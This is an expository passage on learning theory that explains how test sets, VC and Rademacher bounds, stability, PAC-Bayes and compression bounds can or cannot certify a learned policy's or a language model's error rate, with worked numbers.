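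In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound a network's error by adding a bound on the error of a simpler substitute to a bound on how often the two disagree. Of the several ways they tried to bound the substitute's error, an ordinary test bound gave the best result on both of their image data sets. On small photographs, the final bound on the network's error was 17.4%, compared with 28.1% for the next best method. The network's measured error was 5.8%, so even the best of these indirect bounds was loose.

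The certificate applies only to the exact policy that the engineers tested. In the same work, Bazinet and colleagues compressed two language models to 4 bits per parameter and bounded how often the compressed versions would classify a product review differently from the originals. Their tightest upper bounds were about 2%, 200 times the error the engineers are trying to certify. If the engineers tested a full-precision network and then deployed the 8-bit copy, they would have to test the copy too, or show that it almost never differs from the original.

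### Choosing among policies on one test set

Engineers rarely train a single policy. Suppose they train 20, each with an error just over 0.0001, and test each on its own set of 30,000 states. Each policy has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If they deploy one that passed, the stated 95% confidence is wrong. With a shared test set, the chance depends on whether the policies fail in the same states, but the problem remains.

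The union bound does. With N candidates, testing each at δ/N keeps the total probability of a false certificate below δ, however the results are correlated. With no errors the limit becomes

ε ≤ ln(N/δ)/m.

For N = 20 the engineers need about 60,000 states instead of 30,000. For 1,000 candidates they need 99,000, and for a million, 168,000.

The shares can be unequal. Langford gives each classifier c a weight P(c), with weights that add up to at most 1, and tests it with failure probability δP(c). If the engineers expect to deploy the last of their 20 policies, they can give it half the failure probability and divide the rest equally among the other 19. The last policy then needs about 37,000 error-free states, and each of the others needs about 66,000. The engineers have to fix the weights before they see any test results.

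Counting the candidates is harder when one test result influences the next policy, because N must then include every policy that the engineers would have tested if the earlier results had been different. If they learn only "failed" after each attempt and stop at the first pass, there is only one possible sequence of candidates, and N is its length. If they instead see a score with ten possible values and use it to guide the next round of training, five rounds could lead to any of 11,111 policies, and the required number of states rises to about 123,000. Langford describes the same kind of counting for the choices that a learning algorithm makes as it trains. If the engineers look at the individual states where the learner failed and adjust its training to fix them, those states have become training data, and no practical correction will make the test valid.

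The usual way to avoid this is to choose among the candidates on a separate validation set, then use the test set once, on the chosen policy. In the worked example, a validation set would take more episodes from a supply that is already too small.

### Contaminated tests and wrong labels

The bound also fails if the test states, or states very close to them, are in the training set. In imitation learning, the easiest way to make this mistake is to pool the million recorded steps and hold out a random 10%. Consecutive states of an episode are often nearly identical, and about 99% of the held-out steps would have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A learner that looked up the most similar training state and copied its action could do very well on this test and badly on a new episode. Holding out whole episodes avoids this.

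Contamination can also come from outside the recordings, for example when the engineers start from a network already trained on data that included the same demonstrations. Suppose the learner has memorised half of the 30,000 test states. Its perfect score on that half is no evidence about new states, so an error-free test counts as only 15,000 draws and supports a limit of 0.0002. The engineers can make this correction only if they know the share of contaminated states, or at least an upper bound on it.

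A test state that resembles a training state still belongs in the test unless it shares an origin with the training data, such as the same episode or a copied file. In many tasks all episodes start in the same few situations, and a fair test has to include these as often as the expert meets them. If the engineers delete them, the test gives too much weight to unusual states and so measures the error on a different distribution.

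At an error of 0.0001, the labels themselves become a problem. Suppose that the recording equipment logs the wrong action in 1 step out of 1,000. A learner that matched the expert perfectly would still disagree with the log about 30 times in 30,000 states, and its chance of an error-free test would be about one in ten trillion. (If the expert really did slip and the log is accurate, that is part of the expert's behaviour and not a label error.)

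The opposite failure is worse, because nobody would notice it. If the equipment goes wrong in a systematic way, say by logging "left" for "right" whenever two buttons are pressed together, the learner can pick up the same fault from the training data. It will then agree with the log and disagree with the expert. All that the test can establish is

ε ≤ (limit on disagreement with the log) + (error rate of the log).

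Checking each disagreement by hand removes the false alarms but misses cases where the learner and the log make the same mistake. To find those, the engineers would have to check a random sample of the states where the two agree. To show that the log's error rate is below 0.0001, they would need another 30,000 independent checks with no errors. This may be easy if the expert's actions come straight from a computer program, but if people labelled the states afterwards, it is hard to see how anyone could certify an error of 0.0001.

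### Scoring each batch before training on it

Held-out data can't be used for training, but progressive validation partly avoids this loss. Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999) proposed the method in *Beating the Holdout*. Each test example joins the training set once the current predictor has been scored on it. If training goes through the data only once, engineers can do this throughout, scoring the current policy on each new batch before training on it. Every score then comes from states that the policy has not yet learned from, provided that the batches consist of whole episodes. If the engineers shuffle the steps first, earlier batches will contain other parts of the same episodes.

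Write π₀ for the policy before training and πₜ for the policy after t examples, and let M be the average of the n scores, where πₜ₋₁ is scored on example t. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average population error of π₀, …, πₙ₋₁ ≤ M + √(2·ln(1/δ)/n).

The scores are not independent, because each policy depends on the earlier examples, but each score is unbiased given those examples, so a version of Hoeffding's bound still applies. The result holds for any learning algorithm. With one state from each of 10,000 episodes, the square root is about 0.024, which is far too large for the engineers' purpose. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile later proved a sharper bound for a policy selected from the sequence, with a margin that shrinks when M is small.

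M is an average over the whole history of training, and this matters more than the size of the margin. Suppose that the error after t examples is 1/(t + 1). After 10,000 examples the error is about 0.0001, but the average over the run is about 0.001 because the early policies were much worse. In this case M overstates the final policy's error about tenfold. M can also understate it, because the average doesn't include the final policy πₙ and would be the same even if the last update had ruined that policy.

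Engineers can get a guarantee for a single policy in several ways. If they pick one from the sequence at random, its expected error is the average that the theorem bounds. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026) describes a weighting that is never worse than this random choice and can be much better when the policies differ a lot, although it uses some of the data twice. The paper also shows that a natural single-pass version is impossible in general. Averaging the predictions of all the policies works if the loss is convex, but a count of disagreements is not convex. For such losses, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues score each policy on the examples that came after it and add a penalty that grows as fewer examples remain. The policy with the lowest total then has an error close to M with high probability. The penalty is largest for the last policies in the run, which are usually the ones engineers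 want to deploy. To certify the final policy, they have to stop training and score it on episodes that it will never learn from.

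## Bounding the error from the training data alone

Holding episodes back for a test leaves less data for training, and the engineers have little to spare. They would rather train on all 10,000 episodes and get a guarantee from how well the learner fits them. The binomial calculation can't provide one, because training selects the policy for doing well on those same recorded states.

A policy with a per-step error of 0.001 has about one chance in 22,000 of agreeing with the expert on all of 10,000 independent recorded states. But if the policy class contains a million policies with this error, an average of about 45 will agree with the expert on all of those states, and an algorithm that looks for a perfect fit may well return one of them.

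### Counting every policy in the class

The simplest valid bound covers every policy that training could have returned. Let n be the number of independent examples, such as one random step from each episode, and call a policy bad if its population error is above ε. A given bad policy fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |Π| bad policies, so by the union bound the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |Π|·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

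ε ≤ (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class that fits the sample perfectly has a population error no higher than this bound, so the bound holds whichever of them training returns. The formula is the same as the one for testing N candidates on a single test set, with every policy in the class counted as a candidate.

This is the realisable bound, so called because a class that contains the expert is sure to contain a perfect fit. The derivation itself requires only that the learner's training error is zero. If it isn't, Hoeffding's bound takes the place of (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a single policy, the training error falls short of the population error by more than a with probability at most exp(−2na²). Multiplying by |Π| and setting the result equal to δ gives the general bound:

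population error ≤ training error + √( (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Because of the square root, the general bound requires 1/(2ε) times as many examples as the realisable one to certify an error of ε. That is 50 times as many for an error of 0.01 and 5,000 times as many for 0.0001. The table shows how many examples each bound requires to certify an error of 0.0001 at 95% confidence, assuming a perfect fit.

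| Policy class | Natural log of its size | Examples needed, realisable bound | Examples needed, general bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, fixed in advance | 0 | 30,000 | 150 million |
| Networks with 1,000 8-bit parameters | 5,545 | 55 million | 277 billion |
| Networks with 1 million 8-bit parameters | 5.5 million | 55 billion | 277 trillion |

The engineers' network is in the last row. Its parameters take up 8 million bits, so ln|Π| is 8,000,000 × ln 2, or about 5.5 million, and ln(1/δ), which is 3, is negligible. If an episode lasted a minute, recording the required 55 billion would take about 105,000 years. For the 10,000 episodes they have, the realisable bound limits the error to at most 555, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1. Treating all million steps as independent would lower the bound to 5.5, which is still above 1. With a million independent examples,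 the largest network for which the bound could certify an error of at most 0.0001 would have 17 parameters.

A nearly perfect fit to the training data gives most of the reduction in required examples that a perfect fit would. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert on 0.005% of the training examples, half the target rate. If the engineers use the Chernoff bound for each policy instead of Hoeffding's, they need about 360 billion examples instead of 1.1 quadrillion. But if the class is misspecified and its best policy has an error above the target of 0.01%, no amount of data will bring the learned policy's error down to the target.

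Part of ln|Π| comes from counting the same policy many times. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged, so a layer of 1,000 units gives 1,000! copies of each policy. Removing the copies lowers ln|Π| by about 5,900, or 0.1%. Dividing δ unequally among the policies, as Langford did for test candidates, can tighten the bound far more. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds build on that idea.

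### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

If the parameters are real numbers, |Π| is infinite and counting the policies gives no useful bound. Yet some infinite classes are easy to learn from. For example, the policy "brake if the car in front is closer than c metres" has a version for every value of c, but on any 100 different distances these versions behave in only 101 different ways.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension captures this for policies with two actions. A class shatters a set of states if, for every way of assigning actions to those states, some policy in the class chooses exactly those actions. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The braking rules shatter any single distance but no pair, because no rule brakes at the longer distance without also braking at the shorter one, so d = 1.

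On n states, where n is at least d, a class of VC dimension d can behave in at most (en/d)ᵈ different ways, compared with 2ⁿ for a class that can do anything. The proof of the VC bound applies the union bound to these behaviours instead of to the policies. It compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so that only 2n states are involved. As *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) states the result, a learner that fits its sample perfectly has a population error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

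n ≥ κ · (1/ε) · ( d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ) ),

where κ is a constant that doesn't depend on the class or the distribution. The VC dimension replaces ln|Π|, at the price of an extra factor ln(1/ε), which is about 9 at ε = 0.0001. When no policy fits perfectly, the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, as it does for finite classes, and ε is then the margin over the best policy in the class.

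The VC dimension of a network built from piecewise linear units grows faster than its number of parameters. With W parameters in L layers, it lies between c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W for some constants c and C, according to *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017). In the worked example, the 8-bit storage limits the VC dimension to 8 million, because shattering d states takes 2ᵈ different policies. The bound still requires billions of examples unless the true dimension is far below this limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes VC bounds as often vacuous for networks with more parameters than examples.

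### Why a better proof would not be enough

This requirement is unavoidable in the worst case, because for some distributions every learning algorithm needs at least on the order of d/ε + ln(1/δ)/ε examples. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves the d/ε part using d + 1 states that the class shatters. One state has probability 1 − 4ε, and the other d share the remaining 4ε equally.

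Now suppose a coin flip decides the expert's action in each rare state. The class contains the resulting expert however the coins land, so the problem is realisable. But the action in one rare state gives no information about the action in any other, so a learner is wrong half the time in rare states it has never seen. If it has seen fewer than half of the rare states, its expected error is above ½ × ½ × 4ε = ε. Seeing half of them takes about 0.17·d/ε examples, or 1.7 billion for a million rare states and ε = 0.0001.

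The upper and lower limits differ only by the factor ln(1/ε). Steve Hanneke found an algorithm in 2016 that removes this factor, but *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) notes that an algorithm that must return a member of the class cannot avoid it in general. The VC bound is therefore roughly right for an expert whose actions in rare states are unrelated to one another. But the actions of most experts worth copying are related. For example, someone who brakes for a red lorry will also brake for a blue one. The bound cannot account for this because it has to hold for every distribution.

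The no-free-lunch theorem extends the argument to the case where the policy class is unrestricted. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version of it by counting. Suppose there are N states and k actions, and the recordings show a deterministic expert's choice in m of the states. Exactly k^(N−m) experts are consistent with the recordings. In any unrecorded state, each action is chosen by an equal share of these experts, so whichever action the learner takes, it disagrees with all but one in k of them. Without some assumption about the expert, the recordings therefore give no information about what the expert would do in an unrecorded state, however large m is.

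This is compatible with the finite-class bound, which holds for every distribution, because the bound does not guarantee a low training error. A small class fails to fit most experts. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap round after 18. An unknown function gives 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11, and the task is to predict its value at 0. The function x fits and predicts 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits and predicts 9. The straight lines and the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x² each form a class of 361 functions, so the finite-class bound is the same for both.

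Learning theory gives a reason to choose a small class, but not a reason to choose one small class over another. If the engineers fix a small class in advance and it fits a large sample, the fit is evidence about new states and requires no assumption about the expert. But to find a small class that will fit, they must already know something about the expert. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that this knowledge can't ultimately come from past experience, since the same counting argument applies to a series of tasks. They propose favouring programs that are short given the information already available, though they acknowledge that others have challenged the related view that such a preference is a gold standard.

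### How well a class can fit noise

The VC dimension depends on the worst set of states anyone could choose. Rademacher complexity uses the states that the expert actually visits. Code the two actions as +1 and −1, and give each recorded state sᵢ a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. Then

Rad(Π) = the average, over coin flips and samples, of the largest value that any π in Π gives to (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ·π(sᵢ).

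A single fixed policy scores 0 on average, and a class that can match any labels scores 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class satisfies

population error ≤ training error + Rad(Π) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The largest gap in the class is also at least as big as the class's Rademacher complexity, apart from constant factors and small terms. Unlike the parameter count, this complexity can stay small for a large model. For functions that output a weighted sum of their inputs, it is at most the radius of the set of allowed weights times the typical size of an input, divided by √n, however many weights there are. The last term of the bound is still a problem for the engineers, because at n = 10,000 it is already 0.012 before they add anything for the network.

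In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) came close to measuring this quantity directly. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, then again with every label replaced by a random one, keeping the networks and training settings the same. An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters fitted both sets of labels perfectly on 50,000 training images. It classified about 86% of new images correctly after training on the true labels and about 10%, the same as guessing, after training on the random ones. As they randomised a larger share of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily towards 90%. A larger network fitted 95% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

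A class that can fit random labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity near 1, so the Rademacher bound is vacuous. Any bound that depends only on the class, the images and the number of examples has the same problem, because its value is the same for random labels as for true ones. With random labels, the gap between training and population error was 90 percentage points, so a valid bound of this kind must be at least 90 points for the true labels too, where the gap was only 14 points.

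Yet with true labels the network worked well. Its bound was vacuous because it also had to cover labels that nobody would use in practice, so it is not evidence that the error was high. A held-out test gives a useful limit for the same network. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and if nobody had used them to choose the network, an observed error of 14.25% would mean a true error of at most about 14.8%, at 95% confidence. Similarly, the engineers cannot tell from a bound of 555 whether their learner is good or bad.

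A common explanation at the time was that regularisation, such as penalising large weights, kept networks from using their full capacity. Zhang and colleagues found that regularisation improved results by a few points, but that networks generalised without it and some could fit random labels even when it was applied. The experiment is now ten years old and its networks are small by current standards, but theorists are still trying to explain its results. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the same observation, that the learning algorithm generalises well despite having no simple model class. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and the size of the weights vacuous at practical scale.

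### Stability

Stability bounds rely on a property of the training algorithm instead of a count of possible policies. An algorithm is uniformly γ-stable if replacing one training example never changes the learned policy's loss on any input by more than γ. If γ is small, the policy can't have memorised the answers to individual examples, so its training error should be close to its population error.

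For losses between 0 and 1, the classical result bounds the gap by the order of (γ + 1/n)·√(n·ln(1/δ)), which is useless once γ reaches 1/√n. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) improved this to √((γ + 1/n)·ln(1/δ)). Later work reduced it to the order of γ + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) proved that this can't be improved in general. None of these formulas includes the size of the network, but the 1/√n term alone requires roughly 100 million independent examples to meet the engineers' target.

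Stability also fails to explain the random-label experiment, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, because uniform stability doesn't depend on the labels. A network that fits random labels perfectly gets an image right if it was trained on that image and usually wrong otherwise, so removing one image from the training set can raise the loss on that image from 0 to 1. This makes γ about 1. Since γ has to cover every possible data set, it is just as large when the labels are true. Weaker definitions that depend on the data avoid this problem but are harder to verify. The preprint *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) proposes one such definition and claims that it can't explain how some systems that fit their data perfectly generalise.

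### Counting only what training returns

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that a uniform convergence bound, which covers every predictor in a class at once, can be almost vacuous even when the class is as small as possible, containing only the predictors that training would return on typical samples from the true distribution. Shrinking the class is an obvious response to the random-label experiment, because training on true labels never returns the networks that fit random ones, so a bound needn't cover them.

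Their simplest example is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. A few of the input coordinates determine the correct label, and a very large number contain random noise. Gradient descent finds the right weights for the informative coordinates. Its weights for the noise coordinates are the sum of the noise in the training examples, with the sign reversed for examples of the negative class. The noise in a new input is unrelated to this sum and has little effect, so the classifier is almost always right.

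Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set makes the classifier get every example wrong, because each example now runs directly against the noise that the classifier has fitted. The reversed set is as likely to be drawn as the original, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound can exclude a fraction δ of all samples, but the excluded samples must be the same for every classifier. Each classifier has its own reversed set, so most of these sets are not excluded. The bound must therefore cover a classifier with a population error near 0 and an error of 1 on some sample. If every classifier in the class has a population error of at most ε, the bound is still at least 1 − ε.

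Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell which of two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point lay on. Its error on new points fell as the training set grew to 65,000. Yet it misclassified every point in a set made by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label. They also calculated several published bounds for networks that classify handwritten digits. With ten times as much data, the test error fell to about 37% of its previous value, but the bounds became nearly five times larger. The bounds depended on the size of the weights, which grew with the data. This happened when the network updated its weights after every example, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

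Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can be from the population error in either direction. The engineers only need protection against a training error that is too low. In the example, the error on the reversed set is too high, which would do them no harm. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that no such result is possible for one-sided bounds, because if every policy in the class has a population error of at most ε, that error can't exceed the training error by more than ε. Nagarajan and Kolter had already argued that the existing techniques all prove two-sided bounds, including PAC-Bayes in effect, and that making them one-sided is difficult. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that one-sided convergence can fail for a natural class in a regression problem where learning succeeds, so switching to one-sided bounds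 isn't a general solution.

The engineers could get a small one-sided bound by restricting the class to policies with low population error, but relying on it would also be circular. They would have to know already that training returns such a policy, which is what they wanted to establish with the bound.

### Limits on any tight bound

Other researchers looked for better measures of complexity. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 networks and tested more than 40 measures on them. Some looked promising, and others failed unexpectedly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that when the class is large compared with the sample, no bound that depends only on the training data can be tight, meaning close to the true error, for all algorithms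 and distributions.

Suppose that the class shatters d equally likely states, that coin flips decide the expert's action in each, and that training uses at most d/2 examples. One algorithm is biased towards a fixed policy, which happens to be the expert's, and another returns an arbitrary policy that fits the data. Sometimes both return the same policy from the same data. The population error is 0 with the first algorithm, but with the second it is typically about half of the unseen states' share, which comes to at least a quarter. A bound that depends only on the data, the policy and the class must have the same value in both cases, so it is off by at least an eighth in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that such failures affect roughly half of all pairings of algorithm and distribution in this setting.

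Taking the learning algorithm into account does not always make a bound more useful. Parity functions are an example. Each one outputs 1 if an odd number of the input bits in some fixed subset are 1, and 0 otherwise, and any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. An algorithm that favours certain parities can learn those from few examples. But a small sample from an unfavoured parity may also fit a favoured one, and the algorithm then returns a function with an error of one half. The data and the algorithm are the same in both situations, so any bound computed from them has the same value, even though the errors differ. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that, in settings like this, an algorithm cannot both perform well and have a bound that is tight on every distribution.

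The theorems don't apply to a held-out test, because it uses data that played no part in training. They concern tightness across a family of distributions, so they don't rule out a tight bound for one expert and one network. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far the results apply to existing bounds, and recommend that anyone proposing a bound for large models state which distributions or algorithms it is meant to be tight for.

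Some newer bounds do have restrictions of this kind. Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, prove a bound that doesn't grow with network size and that came within 22% of the true test error, on average, for handwritten digits. When there are no more training examples than input dimensions, they construct the networks directly instead of training by gradient descent. Their bound also depends on the geometry of the test set, so it isn't a guarantee from training data alone. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) gives a bound for networks that minimise the training error, without assuming the convexity that stability bounds usually require. When the data set is not much larger than the network, the paper reports an advantage over bounds that ignore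 the algorithm.

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest positive result. It shows that a tight bound exists whenever removing several training examples has little effect on the algorithm's loss, for the distributions in question. This condition is weaker than uniform stability, which must also hold for random labels. The paper also strengthens the negative side by considering any algorithm that fits its data perfectly and favours a certain set of functions. If the number of examples is at most of the order of √d, there are distributions on which every estimate of such an algorithm's error is off by at least a quarter in at least one case in six. It is not known what happens between √d and d examples.

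The engineers could try to use the positive result by retraining without some of their episodes and checking how much the policy changes. They would also need held-out data recording the expert's actions in states outside the training set, because two policies can agree with each other and both mispredict those actions. If the stability has to hold across a family of distributions, retraining on one set of recordings tests it for only one member of the family.

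## Computing a bound for a neural network or language model

The finite-class bound came to 555 for the engineers' network because it counts all 2 to the power 8,000,000 possible networks equally. Applying Langford's unequal weights to the whole policy class avoids this. If policy π has the weight P(π), then ln(1/P(π)) takes the place of ln|Π|. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits n independent examples perfectly then satisfies

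ε ≤ (ln(1/P(π)) + ln(1/δ)) / n,

and every policy, whether or not it fits perfectly, satisfies

population error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(π)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Theorists call these weights the prior. The engineers have to fix the prior before they see the recordings, because otherwise they could put all the weight on the network that training returned. The prior doesn't have to be correct, since a poor one makes the bound loose but not invalid.

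### Compressed size as the cost

Any file format can supply a prior. Suppose the engineers choose a decompression program in advance, and no valid file is the beginning of another. If each file of C bits gets the weight 2^(−C), the weights add up to at most 1, as the bound requires. For a network that fits in C bits, the bound's ln(1/weight) term is therefore C·ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. Ordinary files have no end marker, so *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) adds 2·ln C to this term.

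With 10,000 independent examples, the bound for a perfect fit falls below 1 only if the file is smaller than about 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes. The engineers would have to shrink their 8-million-bit network to 1/555 of its size without losing its perfect fit. Further compression could not bring the bound down to 0.0001, because ln(1/δ)/n alone is 0.0003. With a million independent examples, the bound could reach 0.0001, but only if the file took up no more than about 140 bits.

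Researchers compress networks this much by restricting training. One method starts from random parameters and lets training move them only along d random directions. The starting parameters and the directions can be regenerated from the random seed, so the file needs only the seed and d numbers. The bound applies to the restricted network, which usually performs worse than one trained freely.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

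Storing every parameter exactly is wasteful if small changes to it make no difference. PAC-Bayes bounds take advantage of this by replacing the single trained network with a probability distribution Q over networks. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior,

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over networks π drawn from Q, of ln( Q(π)/P(π) ).

If Q puts all its probability on one network, this term is ln(1/P(π)) again. Spreading Q out makes it smaller. Suppose the prior for one parameter is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training moves the mean to 1. If the standard deviation must shrink to 0.1 for the network to work, the parameter adds 2.3 nats to the term (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If the network still works with a standard deviation of 0.5, the parameter adds only 0.8 nats. A parameter that stays at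 its prior adds nothing, whereas storing it in 8 bits adds 5.5 nats whatever its value.

In the form that Bazinet and colleagues use, the theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once,

average population error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. The proof starts with one fixed network. Write k for the Chernoff bound's measure of distance between its training error and its population error. The average of exp(n·k) over all possible samples is at most 2√n. This is also true after averaging over the prior, provided that the prior doesn't depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the prior's average of exp(n·k) is then at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. A general inequality moves from P to Q: the average of any function under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average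 of its exponential under P. Applying this to n·k, and using the fact that k is at least twice the squared gap between the two errors, gives the theorem.

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to compute non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. They searched for a distribution Q that would make the bound small. The guarantee covers a randomised network, which draws new parameters from Q for each prediction, rather than the single network engineers normally deploy.

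Pre-training on part of the data and centring the prior on the result makes KL(Q‖P) much smaller. Bazinet and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, pre-training on 60 or 70% of the training set. The divergence was only 1.6 nats, and the bound was 14.0% for a randomised network with a test error of 11.3%. They also compressed the training that followed pre-training into about 30 bytes, and the bound was lowest when the file was so small that this training hardly improved the network, if at all. In both cases the network had learned nearly everything from data that the bound did not use, so the bound was close to an ordinary test bound on the remaining data.

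### Whole documents as examples

Language models are harder to bound because tokens in a document depend on one another and the log loss has no upper limit. Lotfi and colleagues handled the dependence by treating each document as one example and scoring it by its average log loss per token. Documents are independent draws, so the compression bound holds for new documents from the same source.

To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with random guessing. If p is the probability that the model gives to a token and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, the smoothed probability is

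(1 − α)·p + α/V.

Mixing a language model's predictions with a uniform distribution over its V possible tokens, with weight α on the uniform part, limits the loss on any token to log₂(V/α) bits. With V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, this limit is about 19 bits, and the mixing raises the loss on any token by at most about 0.15 bits. The generalisation bound therefore holds for the smoothed model, not the original.

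The compression method SubLoRA restricts training in two ways. It requires the change in each weight matrix to be the product of two thin matrices, and it lets those matrices vary only along random directions. SubLoRA gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, including models with over 800 million parameters, but the best bounds were for models that wrote ungrammatical text. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, explain that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Making such a model small enough for a non-vacuous bound takes more than a hundredfold compression, which severely degrades its performance.

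### Tokens as examples

A training set contains far more tokens than documents. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token, even though tokens are not independent. Write x₁, …, xₘ for the training text and x₍<ᵢ₎ for everything before token i in its document. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model π in the class satisfies

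(1/m) · Σᵢ E[ loss of π on a new token i, given x₍<ᵢ₎ ] ≤ training loss + Δ·√( (ln(1/P(π)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ),

where Δ is the range of the loss after smoothing. As in progressive validation, each score is unbiased given what came before, so a version of Hoeffding's bound, called Azuma's inequality, holds for any fixed model. The weighted union bound then covers all the models at once.

Because the number of tokens, m, is in the denominator, a model needs less compression to get a useful bound. Lotfi and colleagues used publicly available versions of LLaMA2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, with about 2 bits per parameter and no retraining. They evaluated the bounds on Amber, a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The table gives their results and a calculation of how much of each error bound comes from the file size.

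| Model at 2 bits per parameter | Bound on log loss, bits per token | Bound on next-token error | Share due to file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% | about 6 points |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% | about 9 points |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% | about 20 points |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% | not applicable |

The next-token error is how often the model's most probable token differs from the one in the text, so it is the closest of these figures to ε. The best bound is 4,750 times the engineers' target of 0.0001. Most of the bound comes from the models' error on the training text, which accounts for nearly 40 percentage points in every row, rather than from the penalty for complexity. That error includes harmless differences in wording, which better compression would not remove, so compression could not bring the bound close to the target.

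The penalty is also far too large. Reducing it to 0.0001 with 1.2 trillion tokens would require the whole model to fit in about 4 kilobytes. If a model predicted every training token correctly, the bound for a perfect fit would allow a file of about 22 megabytes, which is still tiny for a language model.

The bounds apply to the compressed models, which are also smoothed when the bound is on log loss. They cover the prediction of web text, whatever the model is used for. Lotfi and colleagues found looser bounds for the versions of LLaMA2 that Meta fine-tuned for dialogue.

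### New tokens, but not new contexts

The token-level theorem bounds the model's expected loss when a new next token is drawn after each context in the training text, averaged over those contexts. As Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, it does not bound the loss on contexts from new documents.

This difference could be very large. Suppose Amber's documents average 1,000 tokens, so there are 1.2 billion of them. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure, can recognise the openings of all these documents, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using about 10 bits per document. Someone could add this filter to LLaMA2-7B and make the model guess at random whenever the filter does not recognise a document's opening. The combined file would be slightly less than twice as large, which would raise the bound on next-token error by only about 2 points. Yet the model would be useless on 99% of new documents.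 Training is very unlikely to produce such a model, but the theorem alone does not rule it out. The document-level theorem covers new documents, but it is vacuous for a file of this size.

Lotfi and colleagues defend the quantity they bound by pointing out that the next token is often hard to predict even with the context fixed, because many words have synonyms and a new sentence can start in many ways. They sampled next tokens from LLaMA2-7B after contexts from Amber and found high entropy in many cases, including late in a passage. A model that had memorised which token followed each context would therefore do badly on newly drawn tokens. To do well, a model has to learn something about the distribution, which is a form of generalisation.

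They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of four sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to generate the new tokens. The estimate had a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only four models and nearly any measure of quality improves with size. The correlation also involves the estimate rather than the bound. For the three GPT-2 models whose bounds they report, the bound on next-token error rises with size from 74.8% to 89.5%, although the larger models are better at the other tasks.

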